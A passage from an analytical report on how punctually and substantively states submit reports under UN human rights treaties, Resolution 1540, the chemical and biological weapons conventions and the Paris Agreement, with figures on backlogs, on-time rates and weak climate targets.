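| Persons with disabilities | 2.5 | 3 |
| Enforced disappearance | on request | 1 |
| **Total** | **17 to 19** | **23 to 25** |

With the two-year interval for racial discrimination reports, the first total would be 20 to 22. Most states owe fewer reports because few have joined the treaties on migrant workers and enforced disappearance. Without those two treaties, the total is 15 to 17 periodic reports in ten years, or about one every eight months. The Paris Agreement requires seven documents over the same period: five progress reports and two climate plans.

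This reporting is a burden for a small foreign ministry, and each report also leads to written questions and a hearing in Geneva. But some states manage it even after joining most of the treaties. Of the 34 states with nothing overdue at the end of 2017, 23 had joined nine or ten of the eleven treaties and protocols, and Honduras and Uruguay had joined all of them. These states may, however, have more staff than most.

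### The queue for review

A report achieves little under these treaties until a committee has questioned the state about it and published recommendations, which now takes years. On 30 June 2025, 316 state reports were waiting for review, and the committees had reviewed 48 in the first half of that year (United Nations, 2025). The officials who briefed the chairs in June 2026 expected about 86 reviews in 2026. At that pace, reviewing the 316 reports would take nearly four years, even if states submitted no more.

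The wait varies by committee. Two committees would need five years to clear their queues, according to the United Nations transcript, and the average wait had almost doubled from two years in 2023. *UN80*, an article by the campaign group International Service for Human Rights (ISHR), records the disability committee's chair telling the UN General Assembly that the committee had 54 reports waiting in late 2025 and that more than 30 states had not yet had a first review.

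These queues formed while about a third of the reports were missing. If every party had reported on schedule in 2017, the committees would have received 280 to 315 periodic reports a year, more than three times the number of reviews expected in 2026. UN officials divided the number of parties to each treaty by its committee's actual meeting time and found that reviewing every state once would take about 18 years on average and 22 years in the slowest case.

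The chairs have agreed on a calendar under which each committee would review every state once every eight years. With the 2017 membership, the committees would need to conduct about 160 reviews a year, nearly double the 2026 figure. In Child Rights Connect's *38th Annual Meeting of Chairpersons of Human Rights Treaty Bodies* (2026), the NGOs that addressed the chairs support the calendar but accept that the committees cannot follow it with their current meeting time.

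The way the UN allocates meeting time makes the shortage worse. It gives each committee time based on the number of reports received over the previous four years, at a rate of 2.5 reviews a week. When states stop reporting, the committee loses meeting time and has less capacity to review their reports if they resume. More reports should eventually bring more time, but one chair complained that the extra hearings come without the staff to support them, and called this a vicious circle.

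### Cancelled sessions in 2025 and 2026

The committees already had a long queue of reports to review when the UN ran short of cash. UN officials date the shortage to 2018 and its severe phase to 2024. The NGO paper *At a Crossroads* (Amnesty International, 2026) attributes it to governments that pay their UN dues late and to financial rules that leave the organisation without reserves. States' late payments therefore contribute to the committees' delays, as do their late reports.

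In June 2025, six committees each cancelled one of their three annual sessions, which postponed at least 35 reviews, according to ISHR's *Urgent support needed for the UN Treaty Bodies*, a joint statement by NGOs. By the autumn, the chairs put the number of postponed reviews at 39 and said they had lost 30 per cent of their meeting time. In June 2026, the officials gave higher figures, with 40 per cent of meetings cancelled in 2025 and 43 per cent in 2026. The 30 and 40 per cent figures for 2025 may differ because the first measures meeting time and the second measures the number of meetings, or because more meetings were cancelled after the chairs gave their figure.

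The Human Rights Committee, which reviews reports on civil and political rights, lost its autumn 2025 session, as its rapporteur confirmed in UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026). It held no session between July 2025 and March 2026. By 12 January 2026, the UN had confirmed only three committee sessions for the year and had shortened all of them from four weeks, two to three weeks and one to 2.6, according to the United Nations' *HRTB Weekly Update* (2026).

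Some postponements were short. The women's committee rescheduled all eight of its October 2025 state reviews for February 2026. But these reviews took up places that other states could have had, and the committee then had to cancel its summer session too.

Help for states has also shrunk. The UN programme that trains officials to write these reports received as little as 13 per cent of its budget in 2025, and for 2026 governments cut 18 posts, or 16 per cent, from the staff who support the committees. A long cash shortage could therefore delay states' reports as well as the committees' reviews.

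### When both sides are late

The time between a report's due date and its review consists of the state's delay in submitting and the committee's delay in reviewing. Burundi submitted a report in 2024 that was due in 1998, and the racial discrimination committee scheduled its review for late 2025, so the state was responsible for 26 of the 27 years. Cyprus and Kuwait each submitted a report in 2019 that was due in 2020. Both were still waiting for a review in September 2025, and neither was among the six states scheduled for the late 2025 session, so the whole delay was the committee's.

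A state that submits its report a few months late adds little to the total delay if the committee then takes four years to consider it. One committee member told the June 2026 meeting that when the wait is long, the racial discrimination committee asks the state to update its report before the hearing. A punctual state may therefore do some of the work twice, and a government that knew this might reasonably decide to submit later.

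States have submitted far fewer reports since 2019. The officials who presented the figures asked why a state would report when its review was four or five years away. One chair pointed instead to the pandemic, which had stopped committees from meeting in person. Both explanations are plausible, and the totals are consistent with either.

The queue is a much weaker excuse for the states that are furthest behind. From 2015 to 2017 the committees used all the meeting time the General Assembly granted them, which they have not done since, yet at the end of that period 172 reports were already more than ten years late. Liberia missed its first deadline decades before the cash shortage began.

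Slow reviews also make the official figures on lateness look better. No state is on both the racial discrimination committee's list of reports awaiting review and its list of overdue reports. The treaty requires a report every two years, and Cyprus has submitted nothing since 2019, but the committee does not list it as overdue because its last report is still awaiting review. The longer the committee takes, the longer such a state can go without reporting and still count as up to date.

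## Submission counts: Resolution 1540 and chemical weapons declarations

By late 2025, 185 of the 193 UN members had sent a first report under Resolution 1540, though fewer than a third had met the deadline of 28 October 2004. Very few now send updates, which have no due date. Governments are much more punctual under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires declarations every year. About three quarters of the declarations received for 2024 arrived on time.

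### First reports

| Date of the count | Years after the due date | States with a first report | States without one | Share submitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2004 | 0 | 59 of 191 | 132 | 31% |
| 20 April 2006 | 1.5 | 129 of 191 | 62 | 68% |
| April 2011 | 6.5 | 168 of 192 | 24 | 88% |
| 25 April 2016 | 11.5 | 176 of 193 | 17 | 91% |
| March 2022 | 17 | 185 of 193 | 8 | 96% |
| March 2026 | 21 | 185 of 193 | 8 | 96% |

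The counts for 2004 and 2011 come from the International Peace Institute (2012), a New York think tank. Those for 2006 and 2022 come from reports to the Security Council by the 1540 Committee and its chair, and the 2016 count comes from a background paper by the 1540 Committee (2016). The latest count comes from *Non-Proliferation* (2026), an article by Security Council Report, a group that follows the Council's work. Olberg (2006), in *Implementing Resolution 1540*, put the number of states that reported on time at only about 50, which would lower the on-time rate to 26 per cent.

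The median state among the 191 members was the 96th to report, and it did so within 18 months of the deadline. If reports arrived steadily over that period, the median lag was about nine months, close to the lag for the 2025 climate pledges.

First reports under Resolution 1540 were on time far more often than the climate pledges (at most 9 per cent), although the pledges were obligatory and the reports were not. A legal obligation therefore does not guarantee better punctuality than a request. The content of the document may matter more. A first 1540 report describes the laws and controls a state has or intends to adopt, so it resembles a climate progress report more than a climate pledge. But about 60 per cent of progress reports were on time, twice the rate for first 1540 reports.

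The committee carried out comprehensive reviews of the resolution in 2009, 2016 and 2022. Seventeen states had not submitted a first report at the time of the 2016 review, and eight had not at the time of the 2022 review. The number for 2009 must lie between 62, the count for 2006, and 24, the count for 2011.

The committee's chair gave the number of missing states in three public briefings in 2025 but did not name them. In 2016, 13 of the 17 missing states were African, three were in the Asia-Pacific region and one was in Latin America and the Caribbean. Nine of the 17 had reported by March 2022, when Mozambique became the 185th state to do so, and no others have reported since. At least four of the remaining eight must therefore be African. According to the 1540 Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair of the Committee* (2025), delivered in August, the committee wrote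 to all eight in June 2024 and met several of them that year. It wrote to them again in September 2025, according to its *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025), delivered in November.

### Updates

Combining the 2016 background paper with the August 2025 briefing gives the number of reports of both kinds, first reports and updates, since 2004.

| Period | Reports received | Average per year |
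|---|---|---|
| 2004 to 2008 | 331 | 66 |
| 2009 to 2010 | 12 | 6 |
| 2011 to 2015 | 84 | 17 |
| 2016 to August 2025 | 112 | 12 |

Submissions fell sharply after 2008, partly because most states had by then sent their first report, which was required only once. But updates fell too. In the early years, the committee examined each first report and asked states for more information, and 79 states had sent some by April 2006. In 2009 and 2010, all states together sent a total of only 12 first reports and updates.

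The number of updates partly recovered after that. Only about eight of the 84 reports from 2011 to 2015 can have been first reports, since the number of states that had reported rose from 168 to 176. In April 2011 the Security Council extended the committee's mandate by ten years, and from 2014 the committee was revising its records on every member for the 2016 review. Either could have prompted states to submit updates, but the totals each cover several years, so it is impossible to tell from them which did.

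By April 2016, 86 states had sent more than two reports under Resolution 1540, 29 had sent two and 61 had sent only one. Including the 17 that had sent none, 40 per cent of UN members had never sent an update.

Submissions have since almost stopped. Only two states sent additional information in the 16 months between the chair's briefings of March 2024 and August 2025. The 1540 Committee's *What's New?*, a log of additions to its website, lists one national report for 2025, an update from Laos. That document, the Permanent Mission of the Lao People's Democratic Republic's *Note verbale dated 3 June 2025* (2025), is six pages long.

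Some governments still respond to the committee. In 2024, 42 states named or updated their points of contact, the officials who handle the resolution, and 20 did so in 2025. Sending a name and telephone number is quick, while a report on weapons laws needs contributions from several ministries. The committee's reminders evidently reach someone in many capitals, so unread letters are unlikely to explain the shortage of updated reports.

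The Security Council also encourages states to write voluntary action plans for carrying out the resolution. These plans are the closest equivalent here to a policy that a government must write and revise. The committee had received 24 plans by April 2016 and 48 by late 2025, including revisions. The 48 plans came from 39 states, about a fifth of the UN's members.

The 185 states counted as having reported include those whose reports are very old. Liberia last reported in 2013, according to the UN disarmament office's newsletter, *1540er Issue #4* (2026). UN officials discussed a revision with the government in April 2026 and gave it templates. Liberia also has human rights reports outstanding since 1977, but it has submitted every report that had a deadline under Resolution 1540.

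### How the committee works without new reports

Since 2005 the committee's experts have kept a matrix for each UN member, so the committee does not depend entirely on states to describe themselves. The matrix is a table with one field for each element of the resolution's requirements, such as a law against making chemical weapons or a control on exporting nuclear materials. The International Peace Institute counted 382 fields in the version it described in 2012. The committee revised the template in 2013 and 2017, partly to reduce that number.

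The experts fill in each matrix mainly from the state's own reports and add official information from elsewhere, including what governments have told other international organisations. They send the draft to the state for comment. Once the state agrees to the contents, the committee approves the matrix and publishes it with the state's consent.

The 1540 Committee's guide *1540 Matrices* explains the marks the experts use in the tables. An "X" means they found evidence of a relevant measure, though not necessarily one that meets the obligation in full. A question mark means the evidence is incomplete or may not be relevant. "NA" means the field does not apply because the state has declared under a binding agreement that it has no such materials or facilities. A blank means the experts lacked the information to fill in the field. The committee says the matrices are not a tool for measuring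 compliance.

This method lets the committee produce a recent document from old reports. For example, it approved Bhutan's matrix in December 2020, seven years after the country's last report. For the 2016 review, the experts revised the matrices of all 193 members, including the 17 that had never reported. The committee acknowledged that the experts had to rely increasingly on public sources.

Between 2011 and 2016 the number of measures recorded in the matrices rose by 7 per cent worldwide, and the number of states with a legal framework against the manufacture of chemical weapons by non-state actors rose from 135 to 161. Some of the 26 added states will have passed new laws. In others the experts may have found a law that already existed, since a blank in a matrix can mean either that there is no law or that nobody has told the committee about one. A new national report would usually make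 clear which was the case.

The matrices also give governments less reason to submit reports. If a state sends nothing for ten years, the experts will still draft its matrix, and checking their draft is much less work than preparing a report. Checking it may also be enough, since a state that corrects its matrix gives the committee new information. These corrections may not count as reports, so the totals above may understate how much the committee learns from governments.

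### Preparing for the 2027 review

The next comprehensive review is due by December 2027. The committee agreed on the procedure for it in December 2025, and its experts began updating the matrices in 2026. Updates normally have no deadline, but states were to send new information for this review by the end of May 2026. UNODA repeated the invitation in its June newsletter but did not say how many states had replied. In the same newsletter, Laura Navalta, a political adviser at the British mission to the UN, said that the United Kingdom would use the review to refresh its whole matrix.

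The committee has too few experts for this work. In February 2024 it approved five appointments, leaving one vacancy, according to the United Nations press summary *9589th Meeting (PM)*. By March 2026 three of the nine posts were empty, so each of the six remaining experts would have to update about 32 matrices, compared with 21 in a full group. Navalta added that translation was taking longer because of UN staff cuts.

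Politics has also slowed the 1540 Committee. The committee must approve its experts' proposals, and a single member can object. Security Council Report found that the United States wants to loosen this control, while Russia wants to keep it strict. The committee's meeting summaries show no formal meeting between 2 December 2024 and 17 June 2025, because the Council did not appoint a chair until the end of May. The post was vacant again in March 2026.

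The committee should send the Security Council a programme of work every January, but it missed the 2025 submission because its members could not agree on a text, even after six revisions. They adopted the 2026 programme after a single draft.

### Chemical weapons declarations

The Chemical Weapons Convention has a stricter reporting duty. Each party "shall make annual declarations" about relevant chemicals and facilities, with deadlines counted in days from the start or end of the calendar year. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, sends inspectors to declared plants to check governments' declarations.

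The treaty sorts chemicals of concern into three schedules. Schedule 1 covers chemicals with few peaceful uses, and Schedule 3 covers those that industry makes in large quantities. Parties declare the past year's activities by 31 March. Parties with the relevant plants also declare their plans for the coming year, by early October for Schedule 1 and by 1 November for Schedules 2 and 3. The figures below come from the OPCW secretariat's note *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026).

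| Declaration | Due date | States that had submitted by 31 March 2026 | Of these, on time | Share on time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past activities in 2024 | 31 March 2025 | 101 | 76 | 75% |
| Schedule 1 plans for 2026 | 2 October 2025 | 24 | 21 | 88% |
| Schedule 2 and 3 plans for 2026 | 1 November 2025 | 41 | 39 | 95% |

These shares make compliance look somewhat better than it is, because they leave out any state that owed a declaration and never sent one. The OPCW does not say how many such states there are. Almost every country is a party to the convention, but many have no chemical activity to declare, and only some of those send a "nil" declaration. Of the 101 declarations for 2024, 11 were nil.

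Twenty-five declarations missed the March 2025 deadline. Nine of them arrived within eight days of it, and the median was 35 days late. Only those from Turkmenistan, Luxembourg and Kuwait were more than seven months late. Kuwait sent its 2024 declaration on 30 March 2026, one day before its next one was due, and submitted that one on time.

For 2025, 72 states declared on time, including six with nothing to report. The other 66 were among the 90 states that had declared activities for 2024. If all 90 owed a declaration again, 73 per cent were on time, compared with 77 per cent a year earlier, and 24 declarations were missing on 31 March 2026. The number missing may be a little lower, since a few of the 24 states may have had no activity in 2025.

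The same states tend to be late each year. Among states with activities to declare, 14 of the 21 that were late in 2025 also missed the 2026 deadline, compared with ten of the 69 that had been on time. The OPCW asks governments to warn it if they expect to be late. Three did so in 2026 (Ireland, Nigeria and Singapore), and all three had also been late in 2025.

Declarations of future plans were the most punctual. This need not contradict the experience with climate pledges, because a production forecast commits a government to very little, and different sets of states owe declarations of future plans and of past activities. Of the 41 states that declared plans for Schedule 2 and 3 plants, 37 (90 per cent) also submitted their 2024 declaration of past activities on time, compared with 65 per cent of the other 60 states. The 41 include nearly all the large industrial economies, so they have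 more at stake in chemical trade and inspections, and they also tend to have bigger administrations.

### Comparing the two duties

A fair comparison needs the same measure for both, here the share of submissions received that were on time. Eighteen months after the 2004 deadline, the 1540 Committee had received first reports from 129 states, and 59 of these (46 per cent) had been on time. Of the 2024 chemical declarations received after 12 months, 75 per cent had been on time.

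The gap of 29 percentage points cannot be confidently credited to binding law, because the two duties differ in several other ways, any of which could explain it. A chemical declaration is due on the same date every year, and inspectors may visit the plants it covers. Officials fill in standard forms with facts about particular sites, whereas a report under Resolution 1540 has no set format and covers a whole country's laws on three kinds of weapon. The chemical declarations are also a routine that began in the late 1990s, while in 2004 every government was writing its first report to a new committee. States with no chemical industry can mostly ignore the declarations, but the Security Council asked all members to report, including those with the smallest governments.

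Comparisons within each system are more informative because they hold some of these factors constant. All parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention are under the same law and deal with the same secretariat, yet on-time rates for one declaration ranged from 65 per cent in one group of states to 90 per cent in another. Governments thus differ in how punctually they submit, even when the duty is binding and the date is fixed.

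States send both first reports and updates under Resolution 1540 to the same committee, and neither is obligatory. First reports had a due date, and 96 per cent of states eventually sent one. In 16 months, two states sent updates, which have no due date. The due date probably explains part of the difference, but a first report also fills an obvious gap, and governments paid the resolution more attention when it was new. In May 2026 the committee requested the same updates as before, this time with a deadline, so the replies would be a better test of the date alone. Even a good response, though, might be due as much to the approaching review as to the deadline.

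## Studies of content: what the submitted documents say and whether they matter

Climate Action Tracker is a group of research institutes that rates national climate targets. Its *CAT 2035 Climate Target Update Tracker* shows that 35 of the governments the group analyses had submitted a new NDC by December 2021. Twelve of these plans were no more ambitious than the ones they replaced, but all 35 have the same standing in the official registry.

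### How researchers score documents

Climate Action Tracker converts each country's target into tonnes of emissions and compares it with two levels: the emissions it expects under existing policies, and a modelled path for that country consistent with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. If a target is above the first level, the government needs no new policies to meet it. Many targets fall between the two levels. They are inadequate but not pro forma, because meeting them would cut emissions further, though not enough to match the 1.5°C path.

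Human rights reports contain no single figure to compare, so researchers code them by drawing up a list of questions, reading each report and recording the answers. In *Ratification, Reporting, and Rights*, Creamer and Simmons (2015) built a dataset of reports under the treaty against torture, scoring each report's quality and its responsiveness, meaning how well it answers what the treaty's committee wants to know.

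Coding depends on the reader's judgement, so careful studies have two people score the same documents separately and then check how often they agree. Raw agreement can overstate reliability because some of it happens by chance. If two readers each call 80 of 100 reports adequate, they would agree on about 68 by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68). If they actually agree on 84, they have achieved 16 of the 32 possible agreements beyond chance, which gives a mediocre score of 0.5 on the usual scale (Cohen's kappa), where 1 is perfect.

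### Four tests for a pro forma submission

| Test | The document looks pro forma if | Why the test can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| New information | It contains no fact, law or figure that the state had not already reported | Nothing may have changed |
| Changed commitment | It requires no more than the previous target or existing policy | The previous target may have been demanding |
| Required elements | It leaves out parts that the treaty or its guidelines ask for | A state can fill every heading with empty text |
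| Reused text | Most of its wording comes from an earlier submission | Laws often stay the same, so their description does too |

A computer can run the last test by splitting both documents into overlapping sequences of, say, eight words and calculating the share of sequences in the new document that also appear in the old one. A score of 80 per cent would be a good reason to read the report closely, but it would not prove that the report is pro forma, because the remaining fifth might describe an important new law.

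The first two tests come closest to the definition of pro forma, so a document should be called pro forma only if it fails whichever of them applies. Missing elements and reused text are better treated as warning signs.

### Targets resubmitted from 2020 onwards

Japan was one of the first large economies to submit in the 2020 round, but its plan of March 2020 fails the test of changed commitment because it repeated the 2015 target of a 26 per cent cut from 2013 levels by 2030. Japan raised the target to 46 per cent in October 2021, so a researcher who counted at the end of 2020 would have classed Japan as pro forma, while one who counted a year later would not.

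Brazil and Mexico also kept their percentages, but their targets became weaker because the same percentage now allowed more emissions. Brazil again promised to cut emissions to 43 per cent below their 2005 level by 2030, but it had revised its estimate of 2005 emissions upwards. Mexico repeated its promise of a 22 per cent cut from the emissions it would otherwise expect, but raised that projection.

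Climate Action Tracker found that, of the 42 countries in its analysis that updated their plans between 2022 and late 2024, 5 set a stronger target. The share of updates with stronger targets therefore seems to have fallen from 66 per cent (23 of 35) in earlier updates to 12 per cent.

Much of that fall comes from a change in how the group counts the European Union. It analyses only 40 governments, so a total of 42 is possible only if it now counts the EU's 27 members separately. Counting the EU once, as in the 2021 figures, leaves 5 stronger targets out of 16, or 31 per cent, which is still less than half the earlier share. But some of these governments, including the EU, had already raised their targets by 2021, and a second update may only have corrected details.

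The group also defines "did not increase ambition" broadly, to include targets that are unchanged, only marginally stronger, or stronger on paper but above the emissions expected under current policies.

### Weak targets for 2035

A country's first target for 2035 is best compared with its existing policy, because there is no earlier 2035 target for it to repeat. Climate Action Tracker's *Little change in warming outlook for four years* (2025) identifies several large emitters whose 2035 targets add little or nothing to existing policy.

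- China promised to cut emissions to 7 to 10 per cent below their peak by 2035, and its existing policies already put it on course to do so.
- Russia promised a cut of 27 to 33 per cent from 1990 levels, excluding forests and land use. The group expects 30 to 35 per cent under current policies.
- Türkiye set its target against a projection of future emissions far higher than current policies imply, so it can meet the target without doing anything more.
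- Brazil's target, once the group removes forests and land use, lies very close to the emissions it already expects.

New Zealand's 2035 target has a different kind of weakness. It may allow higher gross emissions than the 2030 target did, because the upper end of its range is higher.

Whether Kenya's target looks adequate depends on the benchmark. The group rates the target that Kenya would meet without foreign money as compatible with 1.5°C when judged by Kenya's fair share of the global effort, which is small for a poor country with low emissions. But the same target is above the emissions the group expects under Kenya's current policies, which makes it pro forma by that standard.

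Headline percentages nearly always rise from one target to the next, but the yearly cuts they imply can still slow. PreventionWeb, a UN information site on disaster risk, lists the old and new targets of five countries. The last two columns below give the average cut per year in percentage points of base-year emissions, using the midpoint of each range.

| Country (base year) | Target for 2030 | Target for 2035 | Average pace to 2030 | Pace from 2030 to 2035 |
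|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil (2005) | 53.1% | 59 to 67% | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Canada (2005) | 40 to 45% | 45 to 50% | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| Japan (2013) | 46% | 60% | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| United Kingdom (1990) | 68% | 81% | 1.7 | 2.6 |
| United States (2005) | 50 to 52% | 61 to 66% | 2.0 | 2.5 |

All five countries set a higher percentage for 2035. But Canada's two target ranges meet at 45 per cent, so a Canadian government that reached 45 per cent in 2030 could make no further cuts for five years and still meet both targets. The table shows only the promised pace of cuts. A country that is behind on its 2030 target, as Canada is, would have to cut much faster before 2030 than the table suggests.

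A government can also submit a demanding target without a detailed plan for meeting it. The United Arab Emirates promised to cut emissions by 44 per cent from 2019 levels by 2035, but Climate Action Tracker found no detailed plan for doing so and expects the country's emissions to keep rising. Climate Action Tracker's *The climate is warming and sea levels rising* called the implied acceleration after 2030 unrealistic because the country had left its modest 2030 target unchanged. This NDC still easily passes the test of changed commitment, which measures what a government promises but not whether the promise is credible.

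In other respects the documents have improved. China set its first absolute target for cutting emissions, where it had previously promised only to emit less per unit of economic output. Indonesia stopped measuring its target against a projection it made in 2010, and Nigeria now measures its target against its actual emissions in 2018. These changes make the targets easier to check, whether or not they are stricter. *NDCs*, an article by the climate think tank E3G, also finds clearer targets and better monitoring than ten years ago. The World Resources Institute (WRI) considers the new plans an improvement on earlier commitments and says many smaller and developing countries submitted the stronger ones. Climate Action Tracker concentrates on large emitters and leaves out most of those countries, so its counts probably make the typical NDC look worse than it is.

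Climate Action Tracker projects the warming that would follow if governments met their 2030 and 2035 targets. Where a target is weaker than current policy, it uses the policy figure instead, so a pro forma target has no effect on the result. In November 2025 it projected 2.6°C of warming by 2100 both with and without the targets. A year later, its report *Without rapid climate action, the world is heading to irrecoverable overshoot* (2026) gave 2.6°C with the targets and 2.7°C under current policies alone. By this estimate, the whole round of pledges would reduce warming by about 0.1°C.

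The UN's projection changed more. Its annual Emissions Gap Report lowered the warming projected under governments' pledges from between 2.6 and 2.8°C to between 2.3 and 2.5°C, according to *Lacklustre new 2035 climate targets barely make a dent in temperature projections* (2025), a summary by the German climate institute PIK. PIK nevertheless describes the effect of the new targets as limited, and fewer than a third of countries had submitted one when the UN made its estimate.

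### Whether late pledges were more ambitious

Governments and UN officials defended the delays of 2025 partly by arguing that more time would produce better plans. If they were right, late plans should be more ambitious than early ones.

NewClimate Institute (2025), one of the organisations behind Climate Action Tracker, found that 11 of the 40 governments had submitted a 2035 target by June 2025, four months after the deadline. One of these targets was compatible with 1.5°C, provided the country also gave more climate finance. An earlier count in *Only 11% countries have announced updated climate targets*, an article in the Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, identifies the country as the United Kingdom.

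Of the countries the tracker analyses, 55 now have a 2035 target, or 29 governments if the EU counts once. Two of the 29 have a target compatible with 1.5°C. If the British rating still stands, one of these is among the 11 in the early group and the other is among the 18 in the late group. The late one is probably Norway's, which the tracker judged to be in line with 1.5°C in its November 2025 report.

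Almost every government fails that strict standard, and a lower one gives a similar result. Of the six countries with weak targets described above, three (Brazil, Kenya and New Zealand) were among the 11 governments that had submitted by June 2025, and three (China, Russia and Türkiye) were among the 18 that had not. The late group does slightly better on this measure and slightly worse on the stricter one, but one country moving either way would change both comparisons.

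The final weeks of delay seem to have added nothing to the targets of the two largest late submitters, the EU and China. When E3G took stock in early October, the EU had already indicated a cut of 66.25 to 72.5 per cent from 1990 levels, and China had announced its cut of 7 to 10 per cent. Both submitted the same figures in November.

E3G goes further and argues that the postponements lowered ambition by reducing the pressure governments put on one another. This is plausible but hard to prove, because nobody can observe what the EU, for example, would have promised in February 2025. Climate Action Tracker attributes both the EU's slowness and the weakness of its position to the results of the 2024 elections. If that is right, the EU's target would have been weak even if it had arrived on time. The evidence does not support the claim that governments used the extra months to raise their targets,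 and it is too limited to establish that the delay itself lowered them.

### How the Paris committee treats content

The Paris compliance committee has avoided judging the quality of NDCs. Its members have disagreed over the word "successive", and each reading would allow a different kind of pro forma plan. If a later end date is enough, a government can extend a weak target to 2035. If any other advance is enough, it can keep the 2030 end date and improve a minor section. If the plan only has to follow the five-year cycle and draw on the global stocktake, the government mainly has to refer to the stocktake.

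UNFCCC's 2025 report on the committee records a further difficulty for the members who favour a later end date. In 2021 governments encouraged one another to submit plans in 2025 that run to 2035, but did not require this. A party that sent a revised 2030 target in 2025 could reasonably argue that it had complied with the rules.

The rule for a "maintained" NDC concerns only dates, so a plan that would let emissions double would pass as easily as an ambitious one. All parties passed in 2025, but in March 2026 the committee opened a case against one party that had no NDC covering the date of the committee's meeting. According to the UNFCCC's report on the July meeting, the committee closed the case after the party sent a new plan.

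Some governments have sent the registry documents that relate to their NDC without calling them an NDC or an update. The committee advised the secretariat to ask each of these governments what it meant to submit. If the document is not an NDC, the secretariat can list it among the additional documents, with the government's consent. The government therefore decides whether its document counts as an NDC. This is sensible for a registry, since officials in Bonn should not declare on a state's behalf that it has adopted a new climate target. It also means a government can in principle turn a thin document into an NDC by calling it one.

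The committee has a stronger mandate on the content of transparency reports (BTRs). It may take up "significant and persistent inconsistencies" between a report and the agreed guidelines, based on the expert reviewers' findings. At its July 2026 meeting, 18 months after the first reports were due, it was still discussing what that phrase means.

One obstacle is that a flaw can hardly be called persistent after a single report. The second reports are due at the end of 2026, and experts will need time to review them, so clear cases of a repeated flaw are unlikely before late 2027. Members have asked for advice from the body that handled similar questions under the Kyoto Protocol, the earlier climate treaty.

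The committee has also had few reviews to work from. Experts had finished three by July 2025, and the committee had only 11 final review reports that October. By July 2026 it was considering 43. The secretariat has built an internal database of the problems that reviewers found, which should help members see which flaws are common and which are serious. Members will still have to judge what counts as "significant", since a reviewer may recommend a correction for a missing minor gas as well as for a missing industry.

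Criteria would not give the committee much power. It can take up a case of poor reporting only if the party consents, and a government that submits a poor report on purpose can refuse. Any discussion must also be "facilitative", meaning that it aims to help.

### Short letters and ticked boxes on weapons

The shortest first reports under Resolution 1540 ran to a page or two. A typical short report would state that the country has no nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and does not help anyone trying to obtain them. That covers the first of the resolution's main duties but leaves out national laws and the control of materials. The resolution does not list what a report must contain, so a report cannot fail for omitting these subjects.

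A state's first report almost always provides new information, because the state has not reported before. Even one page gave the 1540 Committee a government's position in writing and a basis for further questions. The same page would be pro forma if the state sent it again ten years later. A short letter may also have been accurate for the poorest small states, since a country with no chemical industry and few relevant laws has little to describe.

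The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has an official way to submit a report with no new content. Its members agreed to exchange information by 15 April each year on subjects such as high-security laboratories, biological defence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks and vaccine factories. On the cover sheet, a state can tick "nothing to declare" or "nothing new to declare" for each subject, and can complete the whole report this way in a few minutes.

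Ticking the "Nothing to declare" box makes a factual claim that could be false, for instance if a country has left out a biological defence programme. It therefore provides information, at least the first time. The "Nothing new to declare" box refers the reader to an earlier form and by design adds no new information. It is still more useful than a missing form, because it confirms that the earlier information holds.

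How reasonable it is to tick the second box depends on the subject. A government that fully described its past weapons programmes in 1992 should have nothing to add in most years. New disease outbreaks occur every year, so ticking the box for them deserves more suspicion. If a state ticks the box for fifteen years, a reader must also find its form from fifteen years ago, which may no longer be accurate. A better rule would let states tick the box for a few years and then require a full form, even if nothing had changed.

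### Whether human rights reporting changes practice

A dull, late and evasive report can still have some effect if the process around it puts pressure on the government. The political scientists Creamer and Simmons have tested this idea for torture and women's rights.

*Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015) examines which governments report on torture and which report well. It found that a government was more likely to submit a report if neighbouring countries did so, if it was committed to human rights, and if it had capable institutions. More democratic governments also tended to write better reports.

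Creamer and Simmons then studied the effect on people's rights in *The Dynamic Impact of Periodic Review on Women's Rights* (2018), for which they compiled the history of each state's reports to the women's rights committee and of the committee's reviews. They treated reporting as cumulative, so that a government on its fifth report has had more exposure to the process than one on its first. They found that self-reporting had a "significant positive effect" on women's rights. "Significant" here is a statistical term, meaning that the effect is unlikely to be due to chance. Even a small effect can be significant, so the result is much better evidence that reporting helps than of how much it helps.

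Creamer and Simmons (2019), in *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter*, used original data on states' reports to the torture committee and concluded that the process also reduced torture. In both studies, they argue that a report and its review give people at home material they can use to press their government. They found evidence that women's groups and other organisations submit their own accounts to the committee, newspapers cover its criticisms, and members of parliament ask ministers what they intend to do about them.

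The main objection is that governments which already intend to improve may also be the ones that report. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 governments are reformers, 50 are not, and reporting has no effect. Of the reformers, 80 per cent report and 60 per cent improve. Of the others, 40 per cent report and 20 per cent improve. About 47 per cent of the governments that report would then improve, compared with 30 per cent of those that do not.

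| | Reformers | Others | Number that improve | Share that improve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Governments that report | 40 | 20 | 24 + 4 = 28 of 60 | 47% |
| Governments that do not | 10 | 30 | 6 + 6 = 12 of 40 | 30% |

Reporting could appear to raise the chance of improvement by 17 percentage points even if it had no effect, because states committed to human rights may be more likely both to report and to improve. This is a serious concern, since the same authors found in 2015 that such commitment does predict which states report.

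Following each country over time reduces the bias, since researchers can test whether rights improve after a report, not just whether reporting countries have better rights. It does not remove the bias, because a new government might decide in the same year to reform its police and clear its overdue reports. Researchers might avoid this by using the influence of neighbours on reporting, since a state that reports mainly because its neighbours do has not shown that it wants to reform. But neighbours may also copy one another's laws, which would reintroduce the bias.

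The evidence base is also small. Each of the two studies describes itself as the first of its kind, and the same two researchers wrote both.

### Three countries where reporting changed little

Krommendijk (2015), a Dutch legal scholar, reached a much less favourable conclusion after examining whether the recommendations of six UN committees to the Netherlands, New Zealand and Finland had each led to a new law, policy or other measure. Most had not, and officials often replied that existing policy already met the recommendation. The exceptions were mainly recommendations that campaigners or other domestic groups had pressed the government on. His earlier book, *The Domestic Impact and Effectiveness of the Process of State Reporting*, covers the same cases.

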